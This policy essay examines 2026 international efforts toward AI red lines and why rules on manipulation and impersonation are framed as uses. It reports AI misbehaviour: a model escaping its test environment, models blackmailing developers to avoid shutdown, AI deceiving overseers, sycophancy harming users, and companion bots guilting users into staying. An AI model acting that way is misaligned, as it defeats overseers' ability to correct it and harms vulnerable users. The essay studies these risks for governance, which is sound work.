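The New Delhi summit does not seem to have produced the first step, an endorsement of some initial red lines. Global Partners Digital, which favours red lines, warned after the summit that AI governance was "drifting into a void" and pointed to the growing discussion of red lines as a realistic way out. It is unlikely to have written that if governments had just endorsed some.

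G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. They adopted nine declarations, including one on making the internet safer for minors, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). The declaration on minors commits them to AI systems that suit the user's age, such as chatbots that change their language when talking to children, and to joint measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The leaders' other discussions of AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

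A commitment to make chatbots suit a child's age falls short of a ban on manipulating the child. For example, a companion app can use short words and a friendly tone and still tell a lonely twelve-year-old that it will be sad if she logs off. The campaign's example on children's safety would prohibit this. The G7's commitment would prohibit it only if the people writing the detailed rules decide that emotional pressure is unsuitable for her age, which is at least a natural reading of the commitment.

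### Evidence without recommendations

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report at the Geneva meeting in July. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who had both backed the Global Call, co-chair the 40-member panel. According to Tanner and colleagues, the report documents links between chatbot sycophancy and severe harm to mental health.

A chatbot can flatter a user into a delusion without anyone directing it to, so a ban on using AI to manipulate people would have no obvious offender in such a case. A prohibition on the AI's behaviour would cover it, and the EU's ban on manipulation might too.

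However, Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations, saying that these would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence. Leaving policy to governments is reasonable, but it is in tension with the panel's point that by the time evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. Some of the experts who met in London in December 2025 had said much the same about manipulation. If they are right, governments will have to decide how much evidence is enough, because the panel has left that decision to them.

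The panel plans shorter briefs before its next annual report, including one on child safety and one on how well different AI governance instruments work. The second might be more useful to the campaign, for instance if it examines whether people notice and understand the disclosures that laws already require.

### Red lines as a topic in Geneva

On 3 July, three days before the Geneva meeting, Global Partners Digital asked for red lines to be included in the meeting's official outcomes and in the work between sessions. The organisation reserves the term for harms that are inherent in a system's purpose, where no safeguard would be enough, and excludes harms that better design or oversight could reduce. It sees broad agreement already on four subjects, including AI built to manipulate or exploit. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act restricts some form of each, so part of this agreement may reflect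 European law.

The test works well for software designed to talk pensioners out of their savings, but less well for a companion app that is meant to provide company and learned in training to make users feel guilty for leaving. Better design could fix that app, so the test would put it outside the red line. Yet Global Partners Digital is clearly worried about such products, because it describes manipulative interactions and psychological harm to young users as already happening.

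The list omits impersonation, although the statement mentions the spread of deepfakes. The test may explain the omission, because the harm of a help-desk bot that passes as human is not inherent in its purpose. The bot becomes acceptable as soon as it discloses that it is a bot. A red line on impersonation would need a different argument, perhaps that disclosure is so easy that there is no excuse for leaving it out.

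Global Partners Digital also argues that red lines create no new obligations, because human rights law already requires limits on practices that nobody can show to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Red lines would apply that requirement to AI. This gives diplomats a familiar starting point, but proportionality depends on the circumstances, and a red line is meant to hold in all circumstances. The tension is mild for manipulation, which is hard to justify in almost any setting. It is much greater for a ban on superhuman persuasion by honest means, because freedom of expression protects both those who want to persuade and those who want to listen.

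The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. United Nations in Ukraine's account of the event, *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026), lists red lines with safety, capacity and transparency as a basis for global priorities, but does not name any specific red line. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, complained that whole societies were being experimented on without their consent. His more specific proposals included a pledge on AI and child safety and controls on autonomous weapons.

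Two speakers raised issues close to impersonation and manipulation. Kalliopi Mingeirou of UN Women said that abusers can now produce deepfakes, sexualised images and "impersonation content" faster, more cheaply and with less skill. She was describing image-based abuse, whose victim is the woman whose face or name is used. A duty to disclose that an image is AI-generated would do little to help the victim, since a labelled sexual image can still humiliate her.

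Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN and one of the Dialogue's two co-chairs, warned that AI "in the bad hands" could serve propaganda and undermine democracy. He called AI a tool, which puts the responsibility on its user. That description fits a government targeting a neighbouring country with disinformation, but not the chatbots in the scientific panel's report, whose sycophancy did not depend on a malicious user.

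Tanner and colleagues report that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions during the preparations, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with things like computing power, skills and infrastructure) highest. Most other groups put safety first. The ranking suggests that a proposal on persuasion would have to compete for time with subjects that more governments care about. It does not show that governments oppose limits on AI, since a country that cannot inspect a model has good reason to want that ability before it signs a rule about models.

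The co-chairs said afterwards that success would depend on practical implementation and that new declarations alone would not be enough. This is sensible for most of the agenda, but red lines must be written before anyone can implement them. Some participants in a Brookings discussion later that month found the Geneva debate abstract, while others thought it was the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance.

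### What the Singapore scientists want to measure

More than 100 researchers, officials and company employees from 13 countries contributed to another document that July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May. It describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", so it should not be expected to contain red lines. But a capability threshold needs a measurement, and the document sets out which measurements the field considers urgent.

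For biological and chemical weapons, the contributors want studies of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities and "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk". They place sycophancy under mental health and consumer protection. There they ask for ways to measure and prevent it, trials of its effects on mental health with a gradual release as in medicine, monitoring to find vulnerable users, and clear incident-reporting procedures, but not for a threshold.

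Their choice is easier to defend for sycophancy than it would be for persuasion in general. The harm from sycophancy builds up slowly and affects some people far more than others, so clinical trials are a good model. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have already measured how well AI changes people's minds, so a lack of experiments no longer explains why a threshold for persuasion would be hard to set.

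A company that monitors users for signs that they are lonely or becoming delusional has to study what they write, and it could use the same knowledge to keep them talking. Regulators who require this monitoring would therefore need to restrict what else companies do with the results.

The Singapore contributors want infrastructure to identify and authenticate AI agents so that others can trace their actions. This would help an investigator find out which company's agent sent a fraudulent message, but the recipient might still not know, when reading the message, that no human wrote it. In discussing child safety and image-based abuse, the contributors also call for watermarks and standard labels for synthetic content. They say the main obstacle is getting everyone to adopt a standard. If so, an international agreement could help here even without new research.

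The document ranks deception of overseers much higher. Its summary lists AI that undermines human control as one of three priorities it calls critical, and describes such behaviour as already a major problem for safety testing. The other two are misuse, with cyberattacks and sexual images as the main examples, and the safety of openly released models. Persuasion of the public and posing as human are not among the three.

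This ordering resembles that of the Beijing red lines of 2024, and some of the same people were involved in both. All four scientists who convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety sit on the Singapore steering committee. The dialogues produced their own statement in 2026, the London Declaration.

### The rights chief's two examples

The most prominent UN call for red lines that autumn came from Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, when he opened the 63rd session of the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September. In *HRC63*, Türk (2026) asked the countries that host AI companies or are part of their supply chains to "come together around agreed red lines" as a minimum. He also wanted independent verification and said he would write to the companies.

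He gave two examples of AI that is "too powerful", a system that escapes from its testing environment and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. He did not list the red lines or attribute either example to a particular company. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, linked the first example to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and noted that several laboratories had published evaluations in which models behaved like blackmailers.

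Stanciuc treats the passage as describing capability thresholds. That is right for the escape, since a system that gets out of a secure environment has shown an unusual ability. It is less convincing for blackmail, because a fairly modest chatbot can write a threatening email if it has found something embarrassing to use. The alarming part is its willingness to do so, so a red line drawn from this example would more naturally be a behaviour prohibition.

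Blackmail is also a way of influencing people, and it is the closest Türk came to mentioning manipulation. But blackmail is coercion, and a blackmailer may be telling the truth. The victims in his example are the developers, as the people who can switch the system off. Neither example covers a voter misled by a chatbot or a teenager made dependent on one.

In his passage on AI, he said that the relationship between AI and "our human agency" would be a priority in the years ahead, and that governments needed to consider AI's effects on the principles of democracy, as well as on work and the environment. He did not mention manipulation of the public, though his references to human agency and the principles of democracy could cover it. Earlier in the speech, he accused technology magnates and populists of trying to make people feel powerless, with help from social media echo chambers, but he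 gave AI no particular role in this.

The omission probably does not mean much, since he covered dozens of countries and wars in half an hour. Still, it is a little surprising from a human rights official, because secretly steering what people think is closer to the traditional concerns of human rights law than a software escape is. In the same speech he did support a specific red line on the use of AI, joining calls for an urgent ban on weapons that kill without human involvement.

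### A vote on who should discuss AI

In the General Assembly's general debate later that month, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five four years earlier. The Assembly's president gave these figures in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), and said that more delegations had spoken about AI than about climate change or human rights. There was more disagreement when the Assembly tried to agree on a text that autumn.

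In late November, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, voted on a Russian draft resolution about AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, reports that the draft passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. More states opposed it or abstained than supported it. Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions, but the UN's own count is safer to use.

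The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development, and it addresses support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. According to Коммерсантъ, it has 13 points. One requires respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, which is a general principle rather than a red line. The text leaves out military uses. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua were co-sponsors. Neither newspaper reports any red line in the draft, on manipulation, impersonation or anything else.

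The objections were not about red lines either. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Global Dialogue. Russia replied that its draft did not duplicate anything.

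Earlier votes help to show what the split means.

| Date | Question before the Assembly or its committee | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Whether to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue | Adopted by consensus |
| February 2026 | Whether to appoint the panel's 40 members | 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against |
| November 2026 | Whether to approve Russia's draft on AI governance | 79 to 57 in committee |

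*The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, described the consensus of August 2025 as a sign of broad support for working on shared principles. Six months later the United States opposed the appointment of the panel, but its European allies, Russia and China all voted for it, as Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reported. Ukraine abstained, and according to UN Press its representative had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated.

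So the European states that opposed the draft in November had not turned against the panel, and their votes are weak evidence of how they would treat a ban on manipulative AI, which the EU already has. The vote does show that states can divide sharply over a text that prohibits nothing when they distrust its sponsor or suspect that it prejudges another negotiation. A resolution on red lines would face the same suspicions before states even discussed what "manipulate" means. It would also need more than a narrow majority to be useful, because Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding and the companies that matter most are in countries that could ignore it.

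### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Russian draft goes to the full Assembly in December. The campaign had hoped for a resolution that month opening negotiations on red lines, but the Russian draft would not open them even if adopted. The campaign's more ambitious goal, to have red lines in operation by then, is even further off. None of the year's summits or UN meetings negotiated the wording of a rule on manipulation or on AI that poses as human.

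The United States and China, the two countries whose agreement would matter most, spent the summer building separate groups. According to the scientific panel's report, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in June supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese project with its provisional headquarters in Shanghai.

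American policy has also moved towards voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The government may learn a good deal about a model this way, but the order gives it no power to stop the release, so a dangerously persuasive model could still be released on schedule. The United States and China had earlier agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. That limit covers military uses of AI, so a chatbot that deceived millions of people would not breach it.

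The second Global Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, alongside a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's agreement on digital policy. Under its present mandate, the Dialogue will not meet again after May. Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends before the meeting, on 31 December, which is also the campaign's deadline.

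## Why manipulation and impersonation are mostly written as uses

None of the main proposals would ban an AI system merely for being able to pass as human. Persuasion is a different matter, because several texts, including the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), treat the ability itself as a danger. These are the main clauses:

| Text | What it covers | Who is deceived | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
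| EU AI Act, Article 5 (2024) | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm, with impersonation as one technique | Any person or group | Use, though the ban also binds providers |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (2024) | AI that does not reveal that it is AI | People who interact with it | Behaviour, as a duty to design for disclosure |
| IDAIS, Beijing (2024) | Deception about dangerous abilities | Designers and regulators | Capability |
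| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | Manipulation and deception that help a model evade oversight | Mainly the people overseeing it | Capability or propensity, with no ban |
| World Economic Forum article (2025) | Posing as human | Anyone who deals with the system | Behaviour |
| OECD.AI article (2025) | Posing as human | Users, and people who meet an imitation | Use and behaviour, in two versions |
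| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, at launch (2025) | Posing as human | Users | Use |
| The Future Society, London meeting (2025) | Superhuman persuasion | A large proportion of users | Capability |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, by July 2026 | Adds superhuman persuasion and manipulation of minors | Large populations; minors | Use, with a condition on ability for persuasion |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | Persuasion, fair or unfair | Anyone the model persuades | Capability, since dropped |
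| Google DeepMind (2025) | Harmful manipulation | People in high-stakes situations | Capability |
| EU AI Office code (2025) | Harmful manipulation | Large populations and high-stakes decision-makers | Capability, with propensity as a further source of risk |
| Shanghai framework (2025) | Persuasion and manipulation | The public | Capability |

Across the whole table, more rows concern capabilities (seven) than uses. But two of those seven protect overseers rather than the public, and the thresholds from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU generally allow release with adequate safeguards. Uses are the most common form only among outright prohibitions that protect the public, and their lead is small, since two of those rows come from the same campaign.

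Within that campaign the contrast is sharp, since the *Global Call* lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-replication under behaviours.

Laws about AI normally prohibit particular uses, as the survey by Schwab and colleagues showed. To some extent, then, the clauses on manipulation and impersonation need no special explanation, and the unusual ones are those on weapons and self-replication. The campaign does not explain on its website how it sorted its examples, so readers have to infer the reasons from the texts or from what other drafters have said about similar choices.

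### Two families of rules

One likely reason is that rules against manipulation come largely from consumer protection and human rights law, which mostly govern how a business or a state treats people. Article 5 of the AI Act takes its standard for distorted behaviour from EU consumer law. Global Partners Digital groups manipulative AI with biometric surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing because they all "undermine autonomy and reduce individuals to objects of control". The other three are things that somebody does to somebody else, so a drafter who adds manipulation to that group will naturally write it as a use.

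The rules on self-replication come from scientists who feared catastrophe. The Beijing statement by IDAIS opens with catastrophic or even existential risks from "misuse and loss of control". A rule about what customers may do with a system does little for someone who worries that nobody can stop it. The scientists gave a reason for their list of red lines as a whole, but not for leaving manipulation of the public off it.

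Together, these two origins account fairly well for the *Global Call*. Its example on weapons of mass destruction closely follows Beijing's, including the reference to the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Its example on mass surveillance cites UNESCO. Posing as human is in the same group as surveillance.

But the area of law a red line comes from does not determine whether it is written as a rule about uses or about systems. Consumer law includes product safety rules, which keep a dangerous toaster off the market regardless of how its owner plans to use it. The Future Society reported that participants at the London meeting wanted to use such rules for AI aimed at children, with standards as strict as those for medicines. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose, so a factory may hold a toxic chemical for peaceful ends. Yet drafters of AI red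 lines turned the ban on such weapons into a rule about AI systems.

Some items on the campaign's own list also don't fit neatly. The campaign puts its rule that people must be able to switch a system off under behaviours, although the rule comes from a civil-society text. It puts nuclear command under uses, even though no item on the list is more catastrophic.

Persuasion is the hardest case to explain if fear of losing control shaped these lists. A system that can talk an engineer into giving it access to a server is harder to contain, as the London participants recognised. Scientists who feared loss of control therefore had a good reason to limit persuasive ability, but those in Beijing did not limit it. The EU code lists manipulation and loss of control side by side. Fear of losing control explains whom the Beijing clause on deception protects much better than it explains the form of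 the clauses in the other lists.

### Skills that help as well as harm

A second possible reason is that nobody can remove a model's skill at manipulation without also removing its useful skill at honest persuasion. A model that is good at getting patients to finish their antibiotics will probably also be good at selling them a useless supplement. Honest persuasion and manipulation can both change a person's mind, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

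Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* describes the problem well, though with an example that is not about persuasion. A system that can tutor children could also help dangerous criminals, because both uses rely on general knowledge and an ability to teach. The same problem applies just as much to weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that the biological capabilities it tracks may lead to discoveries and cures, but it still sets capability thresholds for them, so a capability's usefulness does not by itself rule out limiting it.

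Part of the argument still holds. In biology, a company can withhold help with a fairly narrow set of laboratory procedures, and most customers will never notice. But persuasion is not confined to one subject. It is present in a job application, a lesson on fractions and a leaflet about vaccination, so a filter against it would interfere with a lot of ordinary work.

Terrorists and propagandists also need different things from AI. The London participants feared that AI would give terrorists a "crucial missing link of expertise" that used to take years of training. If they were right, limiting a model's abilities would withhold what terrorists need. A propagandist already knows how to write a misleading post but lacks the labour to write a million of them and the means to get them read. The EU AI Office code recognises that some risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.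 Manipulation is one of them, since a mediocre persuader with a hundred million readers may do more damage than a brilliant one with fifty. A ban on using AI to manipulate people would apply to both persuaders.

This seems the best reason to write mass manipulation as a use, although it is an inference and the campaign has not argued it. The reason becomes weaker as models improve, because nobody can hire a person who can convince almost anyone of almost anything. A model that could do so would give propagandists, too, the expertise they were missing.

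### An ability already on sale

Banning the ability to pose as human raises a more practical problem. Current models can already do this in written conversation, so the ban would cover ordinary assistants that millions of people use. That is a convincing reason not to propose such a ban now, but it cannot be the original reason for preferring disclosure. Toby Walsh proposed his disclosure law in 2016, before chatbots could reliably pass as human.

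Drafters also sometimes propose red lines that existing products already cross. The London participants wanted publicly available systems to be unable to generate child sexual abuse material, which some products could already generate. By the time The Future Society published the results, the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission had opened investigations into major AI companies over sexualised deepfakes of children.

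The difference is that nobody has a legitimate need for a public tool that produces such images, while writing like a person is much of what customers pay for. How widespread an ability is therefore matters mainly when the ability is also valuable. This is a reason not to ban the capability, but it does not favour prohibiting a use over prohibiting a behaviour, because a duty to disclose would leave the same assistants on sale whichever way it was written.

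### When the wrong depends on what people know

When a chatbot writes "I've just got home from work" in a role-play, it is writing fiction, but when it sends the same words to a stranger on a dating site, it is deceiving them. The system uses the same ability in both cases, but the other person's knowledge and consent differ. A drafter who thinks the deception is wrong because of that difference has no reason to limit what the system can do.

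Of all the explanations, this one has the most support in the impersonation clauses. The *Global Call* prohibits deceiving users "without disclosing" that the system is AI. The World Economic Forum article requires only disclosure, and gives loss of trust, fraud, manipulation and emotional harm as reasons for it. But disclosure is something the bot itself does or fails to do, which is why Russell and colleagues could write the rule as a prohibition on behaviour. They concede in their article that context matters for weapons too, since what counts as advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on the user's intent and background knowledge, yet they still wrote that item as something AI systems must not do.

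Missing disclosure describes manipulation less well than it describes impersonation. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), covertness is a common feature of manipulation but neither necessary nor sufficient for it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which tries to define the Act's key terms, similarly treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy. For example, a chatbot can manipulate a user by openly making them feel guilty, and a friend can hide a surprise party without manipulating anyone in a way that matters.

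Disclosure also does not address what Akbulut and colleagues call process harm, the wrong in the attempt to manipulate itself. For example, a notice at sign-up does not make it acceptable to exploit a user's loneliness for the next six months.

### No agreed measure

Drafters most often cite the difficulty of measurement. OpenAI gave this kind of reason in its governance framework, and so did Anthropic when it left persuasion out of its commitments. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune in 2025 said that manipulation is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer kind of risk than help with a chemical or biological attack. The researcher thought it reasonable to address manipulation through terms of service, which are rules on use.

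Manipulation has also been hard to define concretely in Europe. In its *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), European Partnership for Democracy welcomed the code's category of harmful manipulation but found the wording abstract, and wanted it to name concrete threats, such as synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. A taskforce of companies that signed the code has discussed how to define realistic scenarios for testing, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

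An international threshold would be even harder to set. Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation in public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India, and found that results differed by topic and by country. A model might therefore stay below a threshold in tests on British voters but exceed it with Indian investors, and someone would have to decide which result counts.

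Measurement is a real difficulty, but it may not explain the form of the clauses, because drafters have set thresholds for other risks that they could hardly measure. In its governance framework, OpenAI set tiers for loss of control, where a model evades its overseers, but called them exploratory except for the parts on self-improvement. It is hard to see why a similar exploratory tier was not possible for models that deceive voters.

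The London participants were also inconsistent. They pointed out that AI systems already help to improve AI systems, so any cut-off for self-improvement will look arbitrary, yet they discussed an outright ban on models that update themselves while running. Drafters seem to accept a rough threshold when a risk worries them enough.

A court that enforces a ban on manipulative uses still has to decide what manipulation is, but it does not have to decide how much ability to manipulate is too much.

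### Governments, speech and influence

Governments disagree about which speech is acceptable, and some want to use AI to influence foreigners or their own citizens. A rule on uses leaves more room for both. *The Case for Regulating AI Applications, Not Algorithms* (2026), a blog post that summarises an article in IEEE Spectrum, argues that one advantage of regulating applications is that countries can differ over the socially contested ones without making a model legal in one country and illegal in another.

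That could easily apply to manipulation, since what one government calls a public information campaign, another may call propaganda. Exemptions are also simpler to write into a rule on use. The AI Act already has one for military and national security purposes. Police who run fake accounts to catch child abusers would presumably want another, but it would be of little use to them if suppliers weren't allowed to sell systems that can pose as a person.

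None of the drafters in the table gives this reason, so it is an inference, and the comparison with other red lines counts against it. Armies want cyberweapons at least as much as propaganda tools. According to The Future Society, the London participants thought the strategic value of chemical and biological weapons strongly discouraged restraint. Campaigners still wrote the red lines for cyberweapons and for chemical and biological weapons as limits on AI systems.

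Governments that want to control speech also set rules for AI providers, not just users. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* notes that China requires providers of generative AI to demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. This is a strict prohibition on model behaviour. Disagreement about speech probably better explains why governments have not negotiated a clause on manipulation than why campaigners, who did not need any government's permission, wrote theirs as a prohibited use.

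Whether an AI is posing as human depends on what people know, which is reason enough to avoid a capability ban. Inherited habit may also have led the campaign to describe it as a use rather than a behaviour. Mass manipulation depends on reach and has no separable subject matter. These are stronger reasons for writing it as a use than the lack of a way to measure it, though drafters mention that lack more often.

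### Uses, models or companies

There is a wider debate about whether AI law should regulate uses at all. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies and so has an interest in light rules for developers, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who attacks somebody with a hammer, but legislators do not create special rules for making hammers. The comparison works well for a fraudster who clones a voice, because he decided to deceive somebody and fraud is illegal whatever tools he chose.

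The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a less self-interested version of the argument, which *How should AI be regulated?* summarises. They doubt that forcing a company to make its model safe will stop serious wrongdoers, who can get round the safeguards, and they expect it to discourage good uses. Their argument is particularly strong for persuasion, because a model that drafts a moving appeal for money cannot determine whether the charity exists, or whether the customer will send the appeal to ten people or ten million.

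Supporters of rules on capabilities reply that general-purpose AI does not have a particular use in the ordinary sense. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued that separate regulators for industries such as airlines and medicine would miss misuse that cuts across industries, as well as systems that evade control. It wanted rules that become stricter as capabilities grow. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) helps explain the difficulty of regulating by use. Developers build a predictive system for an intended task, such as scoring loan applications, and a regulator can write rules for that task. A generative system can perform many tasks. The same chatbot may help a student with chemistry and later console him about his parents' divorce, without anybody having deployed it for a new purpose.

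Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reject both rules on uses and rules on models as the main basis for regulating the most advanced AI. They argue that use rules can be more burdensome than model rules because they cover so many people. A Texas bill on AI decisions, for example, might have required an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. They also argue that use rules come too late for dangers that arise in training, which users can rarely detect and may be the victims of. They write that if an advanced system might defraud its own users, regulating those users "plainly makes little sense".

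They object to capability rules because nobody can yet specify the dangerous properties well, and because a rule that applies only to models with such properties gives developers a reason not to look for them. That incentive is a serious worry for persuasion, because good tests require thousands of volunteers and a company can easily find grounds to skip them. Compulsory testing by outsiders, which the London participants strongly supported, would reduce the incentive, but someone would still have to decide what the testers should look for.

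Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to large developers as organisations, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That would cover the laboratories whose models might deceive regulators. It would do much less about a companion app with twenty employees that runs on another company's model, although those employees decide how clingy the character should be. They accept that some rules on use may still be necessary.

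### Manipulation that nobody ordered

The companion app is the hardest case for a red line written as a prohibited use. Suppose a company trains its character to keep people talking, by reinforcing the kinds of reply after which users stay longer. Making users feel guilty when they say goodbye works fairly well, so the character learns to express hurt whenever somebody wants to leave. No employee or user asked for this. An investigator who searches the company's messages will find a chart of rising usage but no instruction to manipulate people.

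Neither rules on misuse nor rules on misaligned models would cover an AI character that makes its users miserable while obeying its operators perfectly. The *Global Call*'s example on persuasion would not apply, because nobody has used the system to manipulate a large population, and Google DeepMind's manipulation level concerns misuse. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) also describes rules for misaligned models, but these concern models that might stop their operators from correcting them or switching them off.

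The London participants observed that current business models often depend on systems that maximise engagement, and that these systems tend to amplify manipulative content because it holds people's attention.

Use prohibitions also tend to take effect after the harm, which may never occur as a single event. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) criticised the first draft of Article 5 because harm can build up for years without any one incident being serious enough to count. The paper mentions personalisation and measures of how long users stay as particular concerns, and notes that the law on violence between partners increasingly considers the whole relationship instead of isolated incidents. The final Act is somewhat better, since it also covers harm to groups and the Commission takes duration into account. But an authority must still show that significant harm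 has happened or is likely, which is hard when each of a user's conversations looks much like the one before.

One good reply from defenders of the use form is that although nobody ordered the manipulation, somebody chose the training target. A law could forbid companies to train companion characters to maximise the time users spend with them. Identifiable people make that decision, and it leaves records. An authority would not have to prove that anyone had been manipulative. Such a law would cover the clearest cases, but not a model that learned to flatter because human judges gave flattering answers higher marks when the company had asked them only to reward helpfulness.

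The other reply is that the law need not require intent, and the European Commission does not read Article 5 as requiring it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), which relies on a draft of the Act, argues that a provider can be responsible for harm that was reasonably foreseeable. It mentions the case of Eliza, a chatbot that a Belgian man talked to for weeks before he killed himself. Such cases are now public, so a provider can hardly claim that nobody could have expected them, although foreseeability became easier to establish only because people had already been harmed.

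### What a behaviour prohibition would add

A behaviour prohibition applies even when there is no identifiable offender. If the rule is that a system must not manipulate the people who talk to it, the developer of a companion that makes users feel guilty is responsible whether that behaviour came from an instruction, a training target or an accident. The World Economic Forum article recommends behavioural red lines particularly for unintended harms. A rule against manipulation would also place no limit on honest persuasion.

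What a behaviour prohibition covers then depends on how the drafter defines manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* suggests looking at a system's incentives, intent and covertness. It borrows a definition of intent that can apply to a machine, under which a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. The companion has an obvious incentive, since training rewarded long conversations, but its intent is doubtful, because it may produce the hurt reply without any plan. A behaviour prohibition that required intent would therefore bring back the problem it was supposed to solve. The definition used by Akbulut and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it covers only influence that "deliberately" gets round a person's reasoning.

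A drafter could avoid much of this by listing specific acts. The OECD.AI article suggests listing special cases as one way to clarify a vague red line such as power-seeking, and the same approach would help with manipulation. One good candidate is prompts that encourage children to hide conversations from their carers, which the London participants objected to. A tester can search transcripts for these without a theory of manipulation. The list should also include claiming to be human and, arguably, claiming to suffer when the user leaves. It would be incomplete, and developers might train systems to stay just outside it, but it would define what they have to prove their systems don't do.

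Researchers can also test for behaviour of this kind. In one version of their experiment, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal without telling it to use manipulative techniques, and instructed it not to deceive anyone. They then measured how often it used such techniques anyway. They argue that evaluators can reliably observe a model's conduct before release. A test for companions would need to omit the hidden goal and run for months, whereas this experiment required only five exchanges.

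Rules on model behaviour and rules on use can work together, and OpenAI already combines its usage policies with the *Model Spec* (2025). But the company admits that the models it has released do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. That gap is tolerable in a statement of aims, but not under a red line that requires proof of compliance before release. It might be small enough to fix for a rule against posing as human, but probably not for a general rule against manipulation.

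### Capability limits and lawful speech

A capability limit would stop the persuasive companion before anyone used it, without requiring anyone to identify an offender or establish intent. But it would also restrict people who have done nothing wrong. A patients' group that can't afford a publicist might use a highly persuasive model to make an honest case for a new clinic. A ban would take the model away from the group, while the health ministry would still have its professional communications staff. In experiments, models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with checkable claims, so a limit on persuasion might well restrict how much information a model can give people. Restricting instructions for making a nerve agent raises no comparable difficulty, since very little legitimate debate depends on them.

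This asymmetry is a better reason to treat manipulation differently from weapons than the lack of a measure, because it would remain even if someone invented a perfect test. But it offers less protection to extreme persuasion. A system that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, the critical level in OpenAI's first framework, would leave listeners little freedom to make up their own minds, so free expression would be an odd reason to protect it.

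Below that level, a regulator could make release conditional on tests and monitoring without banning the model's use in honest campaigns. The EU code works roughly this way, though such a threshold is not a red line in the strict sense.
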